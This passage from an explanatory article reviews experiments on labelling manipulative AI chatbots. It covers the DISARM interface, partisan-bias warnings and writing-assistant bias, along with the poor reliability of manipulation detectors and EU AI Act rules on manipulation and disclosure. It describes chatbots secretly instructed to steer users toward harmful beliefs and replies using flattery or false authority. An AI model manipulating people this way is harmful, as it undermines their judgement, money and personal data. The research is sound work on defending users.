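The control group moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, and the group with labels moved 3.3. The difference is 12 points, or 78% of the control group's shift. After adjusting for topic, the researchers estimated the difference at 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

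The 12-point difference is more reliable than the 78% reduction, because the experiment had no group that talked to an honest chatbot. Participants discussed a statement they had rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again, even if nothing has influenced them. Suppose ratings would have risen by 3 points anyway. The chatbot's effect would then be 12.3 points without labels and 0.3 with them. The difference would still be 12 points, but the labels would have removed nearly all of the effect instead of 78% of it.

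A more serious worry is that some people may have lowered their rating to avoid looking as if they had fallen for manipulation, because the labels told them what the chatbot was steering them to believe and the final question asked whether they believed it. Asking again weeks later, or watching what people did with their money or personal data, would help show whether the labels had protected their judgement.

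### Why one worked and the other didn't

A third experiment helps explain the contrast. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed to stay truthful, tried to change each person's mind in three rounds of conversation. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. A stronger version of this warning also linked OpenAI's Sam Altman to that party and showed him with one of its politicians.

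| Study | When people were told | What they were told | Task | Reduction in the AI's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell writing assistant | Before or after | The suggestions are biased | Writing an essay | None detected |
| DISARM | During | The phrase, the tactic and the hidden aim | Asking for advice | 78% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Before | The model is biased against your party | Discussing an economic belief | 23% or 28% |

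The gap between the last two results looks larger in percentages than it is in points. GPT-4.1 lowered belief in the misconception by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and the stronger warning reduced that effect by 0.34 points. On a scale from 0 to 100, that reduction would be 8.5 points, not far from DISARM's 12.

**Timing.** People have to remember an early warning while thinking about something else, and if they are told afterwards, they have to undo a change they may not have noticed. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may need help while they are seeing the biased suggestions. DISARM provided that kind of help. But DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings worked even though they came before the conversation, so timing alone can't explain why the early Cornell warning didn't work.

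In the DISARM experiment, the researchers revealed the hidden aim to everyone after the final belief rating. The control group's rating of the advice's accuracy then fell from 4.9 to 3.9 out of 7, so learning the aim changed how they saw the advice. But the researchers didn't ask participants to rate the original belief again, so the experiment didn't test whether a late warning could undo the shift in belief.

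DISARM pointed to the phrase and revealed its aim, whereas a general warning that a text is biased doesn't tell readers which sentence to distrust. DiGiuseppe and Robison also gave one group a general message about biases that AI companies try to correct, and both party warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than this message did. That supports naming the direction of a bias, but the party warnings also gave people a motive to resist, since few partisans want the other side to persuade them.

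It also matters whether people can check the AI's work. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), participants classified tissue samples, first with AI recommendations that were wrong for certain samples and then without any. As the title indicates, a warning reduced the bias people picked up from the AI. A participant who distrusts a recommendation can look at the sample again, but someone writing about the death penalty has no similar way to check what they would have thought without the AI's suggestions.

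People may resist a chatbot's argument more easily than one they have written themselves. Williams-Ceci gives three possible reasons why writing could change a person's views. People may adjust their opinion to match what they wrote, infer their opinion from it, or find the arguments they used easier to remember. In each case, a warning about the assistant would come too late or be irrelevant, because the words now seem to be the writer's own. The weaker effect of the list of arguments fits this explanation. Participants in the DISARM experiment also wrote messages, but these were mostly short replies to advice.

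Specificity and writing seem the most plausible explanations, but the studies differed in too many ways to separate them. A direct test would use the same labels in a chatbot and a writing assistant. If the labels worked only in the chatbot, writing would be the likely cause. Some participants could also read the full list of tactics and aims before they started. If this worked as well as the labels, the detail would matter more than the timing.

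### Do labels weaken good arguments too?

In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, GPT-4.1 argued for the consensus view of economists, so people who resisted it were more likely to keep a mistaken belief. Among those who had strongly held the misconception, 34.4% of people who saw no warning gave it up completely, compared with 22.1% of people who read the stronger warning. Those who read the stronger warning stayed interested in the conversation, writing more and arguing more.

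The warnings therefore made people harder to persuade even when the arguments were sound. People who had read the stronger warning still shifted their views about three-quarters as much as the control group did, but a politician could use such a warning to make supporters less likely to accept accurate information.

DISARM marks individual replies, which might avoid this problem by letting people reject the manipulative parts and keep the rest. But participants also became more negative about the chatbot in general, rating it as less capable (4.1 out of 7, compared with 5.1 in the control group) and its advice as less accurate (3.8, compared with 4.9). This distrust was reasonable, since the chatbot really was manipulative. To find out whether labels help people tell good advice from bad, researchers would also have to test the interface on an honest chatbot, with some false alarms, and measure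 how much useful advice people rejected.

Disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can also make people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust, according to earlier research cited by Smith and colleagues. In their own experiment, people who saw labels still planned to act on some of the advice to a moderate degree, at 3.2 out of 7 compared with 4.2 in the control group.

Most people shown labels didn't confront the chatbot either. They carried on with the conversation in 40.5% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%. They questioned its arguments about six times as often as its motives. People who mostly went along with the chatbot moved further towards its aim (r = 0.28). This doesn't show that arguing back protects anyone, because people who were never going to agree had more reason to argue.

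### What people notice without labels

Labels help most when people would otherwise miss the manipulation. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied what manipulation people recognise on their own. A "dark pattern" originally meant a website design that tricks or pressures people, such as a hidden opt-out. Shi and colleagues apply the term to chatbot replies that steer people, intentionally or not, towards beliefs or choices they might not otherwise adopt.

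In one study, 34 people saw eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. Participants readily spotted false claims of authority, commercial motives, intrusive questions, overconfidence and agreement without reasons. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or accepted them as normal for a chatbot, especially when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement. A few preferred the manipulative replies because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining.

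Participants compared two replies side by side, which makes a manipulative one easier to recognise. Real users see only one reply, so they probably miss more manipulation. The experts who rarely mentioned their agent when justifying their choices also had no neutral version to compare it with.

Smith and colleagues found something similar in interviews they held while designing DISARM. Their first chatbot was so pushy that people recognised its purpose without help and had little reason to open the labels, so the researchers made it subtler. One participant said the labels explained a feeling that the chatbot was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how."

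Participants in Shi and colleagues' study also disagreed about whom to blame. Some blamed companies and developers, some the model and some users, and they often described the responsibility as shared or unclear. This matters for labels because a user who blames the model may look for a better chatbot, while one who blames the company may complain to it or to a regulator.

### Who would supply the labels?

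DISARM's labels were accurate because they came from the chatbot doing the manipulating. Before each reply, the software made the chatbot choose a tactic and a hidden aim, and the interface displayed that choice. A company that secretly steers its users could build the same system, but it would have little reason to. Anyone else who wanted to label the tactics would have to infer them from the conversation.

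Smith and colleagues tried this and gave up. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies, and their agreement was only moderate (kappa between 0.35 and 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement). An AI classifier's labels barely agreed with theirs (kappa between 0.01 and 0.11). In the earlier Puppet Master research, two trained annotators chose the same tactic for only 55% of replies. If people can't agree on which tactic a reply contains, there is no clear standard for training a detector.

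Even a much better detector could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one in 100 replies is manipulative, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 replies, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 495, so only about 15% of its labels would be right. Users would soon learn to ignore the labels or come to distrust a mostly honest chatbot.

Many cases in earlier sections also contained no tactic to detect. Leaving out the regulator, or giving honest reasons for one way of weighting farms, would look normal in any single reply. A more practical label would disclose the instruction instead of judging the reply. Writing a label such as "The shop has told this assistant to recommend its warranty" requires access to the system prompt but no theory of manipulation.

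When one company builds a product on another's model, the model's maker may be able to supply that label, since its software processes the system prompt, but doing so would expose a paying customer. When the same company makes the model and writes the instructions, there is no other company in that position. Publishing the prompt would help, though as the Grok case showed, outsiders need some way to check that it is complete. An independent auditor or regulator could inspect it, but companies are unlikely to allow inspections unless the law requires them.

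### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules on manipulation and on telling people that they are using AI. Article 5, whose bans have applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits some manipulative AI systems. For the ban to apply, a system has to meet several conditions:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision.
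- As a result, someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

The law doesn't require intent to cause harm. The Act's introductory text refers especially to important effects on physical health, mental health or finances, and it excludes ordinary lawful advertising. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, with the same threshold of significant harm. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

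The harm threshold excludes much of the steering in these experiments. A writing assistant that moves opinions on fracking by 12 points has changed a belief, but it hasn't necessarily caused a decision, let alone a harmful one. A chatbot that secretly pushes someone to put their savings into a risky investment is a much stronger case. Small effects on millions of people are harder to classify. The Act mentions harm to groups, but an investigator would still have to show that the system changed decisions in a way likely to cause significant harm. Researchers could do this kind of analysis in the experiments only because they had control groups.

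Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious from the context. Providers must make this clear no later than the first interaction. The article also covers AI-generated images, audio, video and text, and systems that infer emotions. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments, known as the digital omnibus, that included more time for existing systems to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. The proposal left the ban on manipulation and the duty to identify a chatbot unchanged.

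Neither article requires a company to show users its system prompt, or even to reveal that the prompt favours one side. A regulator investigating a harmful system under Article 5 might want to see the prompt as evidence, but that wouldn't disclose it to the public. Other laws may fill some of this gap. EU consumer law, for example, prohibits businesses from misleading customers by leaving out important information, whether or not they use AI.

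A company can satisfy Article 50's rule for chatbots with a line such as "You are chatting with an AI assistant", whatever the chatbot's hidden instructions contain. People in the control group of the DISARM experiment knew they were chatting with an AI and still moved 15 points towards the chatbot's harmful aim.
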